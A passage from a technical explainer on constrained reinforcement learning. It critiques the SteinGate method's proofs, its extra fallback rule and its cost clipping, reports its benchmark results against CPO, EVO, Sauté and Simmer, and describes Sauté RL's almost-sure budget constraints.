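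Chemingui and colleagues prove that U is an upper bound on the policy's risk if λ, the weight on the smooth part, is large enough. It must be at least 1, so the proof doesn't cover their default of 0.1. They also prove that an update keeps the risk within ε if λ exceeds a ratio whose denominator is a cautious estimate of the total penalty. With 16 episodes and 95% confidence, at least 0.77 is subtracted from that estimate to allow for sampling error. For a policy close to the reference, the estimate would normally be zero, so no finite λ would be enough.

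The default settings seem to describe an h that jumps from 0 to 1 at half the budget, with a limit of ε = 0.10. If so, the default smooth curve, a Beta(2, 5) distribution, has a risk of about 0.11. The printed algorithm uses this number as the reference risk, so U could never fall below the limit.

The results would then depend entirely on an extra rule. When almost no episodes reach the budget and the observed average of h is no higher than the reference's, the program uses that average in place of U. On the goal tasks, which use 16 episodes per update, the rule applies roughly when no episode reaches the budget and at most one exceeds half of it. This simple, cautious rule may well explain the results without any Stein discrepancy.

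Clipping also removes information about how far a cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25, costs of 26 and 25,000 both become 1. SteinGate would rate the one-in-a-hundred policy as safer than the one-in-ten policy because its costs reach the budget less often. It effectively limits the probability of reaching the budget, although costs close to the budget also have some effect. Heavy tails are easy to handle this way because clipped costs cannot exceed 1, but clipping discards the size of the extreme costs, which is what makes heavy tails dangerous.

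#### SteinGate's results

Chemingui and colleagues compared five methods over six training runs of ten million steps. "Within budget" is the share of episodes in the last fifth of training that met the budget of 25, and "return" is the average reward of those episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 within budget | Return | CarGoal1 within budget | Return | PointCircle1 within budget | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
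| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 | 25.7% | 22.86 | 77.5% | 47.16 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 | 99.7% | 3.23 | 99.0% | 44.27 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.26 | 57.5% | 17.54 | 99.2% | 41.25 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 | 69.8% | 15.62 | 91.5% | 40.80 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 | 99.8% | 12.65 | 99.2% | 46.15 |

On PointGoal1, SteinGate had a return of 9.77, compared with 3.68 for EVO, and stayed within budget equally often. On CarGoal1, its return was almost four times EVO's. Chemingui and colleagues also say that SteinGate consistently beat Sauté and Simmer on return, but on the two goal tasks Sauté and Simmer both had higher returns, with many more violations.

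SteinGate's comparison with EVO depends partly on how EVO was configured. EVO's public code left nine settings undocumented, so their values were chosen from the EVO paper's descriptions and a limited search. SteinGate's advantage is much smaller on the circle tasks, where EVO also did well.

SteinGate stayed safe in further tests with 8, 16 or 32 episodes per update. With a budget of 10 instead of 25, its cost stayed close to the limit and sometimes slightly exceeded it.

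The table doesn't show how bad the remaining violations were. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes went over budget. If a step costs at most 1, those episodes could cost up to 1,000 each, and the worst tenth of episodes could average as much as 150. The true average is probably far lower, but a method that clips costs gives the agent no incentive to keep it low.

### Budgets that hold with certainty

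A designer can also require each episode to stay within budget with probability one. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) does this by adding the remaining budget to the agent's observations and changing the objective so that the agent no longer benefits from exceeding it. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified problem, and one policy can adapt to different budgets.

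With a budget of 25, the one-in-ten and constant policies satisfy this constraint, and the one-in-a-hundred policy does not. It is the only one of these constraints that rules out every disaster, however rare. But no policy can satisfy it if every available policy has some chance of an unavoidable accident, or if costs have an uncapped Pareto tail.

A trained policy may also exceed the budget, even though the constraint requires certainty that it won't. In Chemingui and colleagues' tests, Sauté stayed within budget in over 99% of episodes on the circle tasks, but in fewer than 60% on the goal tasks.
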